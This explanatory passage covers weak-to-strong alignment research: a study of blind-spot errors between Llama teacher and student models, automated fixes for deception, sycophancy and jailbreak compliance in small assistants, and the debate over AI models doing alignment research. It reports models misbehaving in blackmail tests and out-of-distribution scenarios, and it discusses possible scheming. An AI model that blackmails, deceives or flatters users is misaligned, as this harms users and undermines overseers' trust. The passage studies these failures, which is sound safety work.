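*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that strong students can behave well in areas their weak teachers know and misbehave in areas the teachers don't. Osooli and colleagues studied a similar failure, blind-spot errors, in which the student is confidently wrong while the teacher is unsure. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. The teacher trained on 5,000 pairs of replies with human labels and then relabelled another 5,000 for the student. They tested four combinations of training methods on two datasets, giving eight settings.

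The table gives the share of the student's errors that were blind spots, meaning that the student had less than 25% confidence in the reply people preferred while the teacher had between 25% and 75%. The variance shows how much the student's confidence changed when the researchers repeated the teacher's labelling three times.

| Teacher's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: variance | Blind-spot share | HH-RLHF: variance | Blind-spot share |
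|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| SFT → reinforcement learning | 0.016 | 1.9% | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 45.7% | 0.050 | 7.3% |

The student's variance was the best predictor of the blind-spot share. Their rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put all eight settings in the same order, and it was still 0.89 without the most extreme setting. But variance doesn't explain every difference between settings. On HH-RLHF, the last row has a higher variance than the second but fewer blind-spot errors, perhaps because the teacher's training changed which pairs it was unsure about. Osooli and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because it covers only eight settings and one model family.

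Students trained with SFT, the method the proposal uses, made few blind-spot errors, but across the eight settings they picked the reply that people preferred in only 44% to 53% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as guessing would. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student that has learned the task well would make confident mistakes where its teacher is unsure. The teacher also chose between existing replies rather than writing its own.

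Osooli and colleagues also proved a limit on the student's error that doesn't need the assumptions of the misfit theorem:

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\text{teacher's error}}+\sqrt{\text{misfit}}\Big)^2.$$

If the teacher's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the student's error could be as high as 0.09, more than twice the teacher's. Under the earlier theorem, it could be at most 0.03. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a good sign only when the student has reliable knowledge of its own, and nobody can assume that in an area the teacher doesn't understand.

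### Fixes that worked on larger models

There is also evidence that what works on a small model can work on a larger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in open assistants with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviours included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each fix was a program that trained one of these models for about half an hour.

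For all ten problems, the leading fix improved the model's score on a test that Claude had not seen during its search. The researchers then applied selected fixes to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The larger models also generally behaved better in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

These experiments transferred training methods, not a weak teacher's values. Almost every method Claude proposed built its training data from simple rules and the answers of the model being trained. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained a model on those of its own answers that didn't give in to the user. A larger model trained this way would learn from its own answers, and the smaller model's results would serve only as evidence that the method works.

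The results suggest that models of different sizes share some faults, and that similar methods reduce them. They don't show that training a larger model on a small model's answers can teach it how to behave in situations the small model couldn't handle. The method also needs a test for each fault, and Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may be too new, or too minor in weaker models, for anyone to have written one. Methods don't always transfer, either. Anthropic saw no clear improvement when it tried an earlier weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4.

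### Should aligned models help align their successors?

ALBA relied on each aligned agent to help train a more capable one. In the current version of this idea, often called *bootstrapping*, AI models would do much of the alignment research. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, argues for it in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still understand such a model's work, and if they are capable of working out how to align a superintelligence, the model is too.

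Leike is encouraged by how well simple changes to the training data have worked. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic's models have almost never misbehaved in the blackmail tests and similar tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models have so far been more aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. But Kutasov and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to those tests. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Leike says that alignment is still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models write, and that the harder problem remains unsolved.

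Critics think bootstrapping is too dangerous to rely on. Developers would be using an untested technique on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could be catastrophic. If people can't align a model smarter than themselves, they also can't trust its research on how to do so. Some also doubt that companies would carry out the plan, because most of their human researchers work on making models more capable, and companies might assign AI researchers the same way.

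One reply to the last point is that alignment may not need a larger share of the work, because a company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment would get far more research from the same 5% once AI models could do it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, accepts that automating this research could fail in many ways. He still thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work, because building superintelligence safely may require a lot of research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. A comment on his essay counters that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because developers can measure its success by revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement.

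*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that bootstrapping could produce misleading safety assessments even if the models aren't scheming. Training on human feedback rewards whatever research people approve, even when they can't check it well enough to know whether it is correct. Researchers can also reach a wrong overall safety assessment from correct evidence if they misjudge how the pieces are related. A commenter on Leike's post adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while closely related models might make the same ones. Supporters answer that people will continue to evaluate the important results as AI takes over more of the work.

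Some of these objections apply less strongly to training on a weak teacher's answers. People can judge most of the answers by reading them, because the teacher is less capable than the student and often less capable than the people checking it. Sampling also takes little effort, so a company wouldn't need to take many researchers off other work. If an ordinary assistant turns out badly, its developers can usually find the problem in testing and retrain it.

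The objection about shared mistakes applies fully, since a single teacher may write every answer. The objection about unknown difficulty applies wherever people can't tell whether the student is behaving well, because they wouldn't recognise its failures in testing.

Leike's argument also supports the proposal less than it might seem to. A model that does alignment research can study the student, notice a new kind of failure and design training data to correct it. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, it tried more than 50 solutions and could see how well they worked. A teacher that only supplies answers doesn't get this feedback. If the student has an ability that the teacher lacks, someone else has to notice the gap and provide examples of using that ability well.
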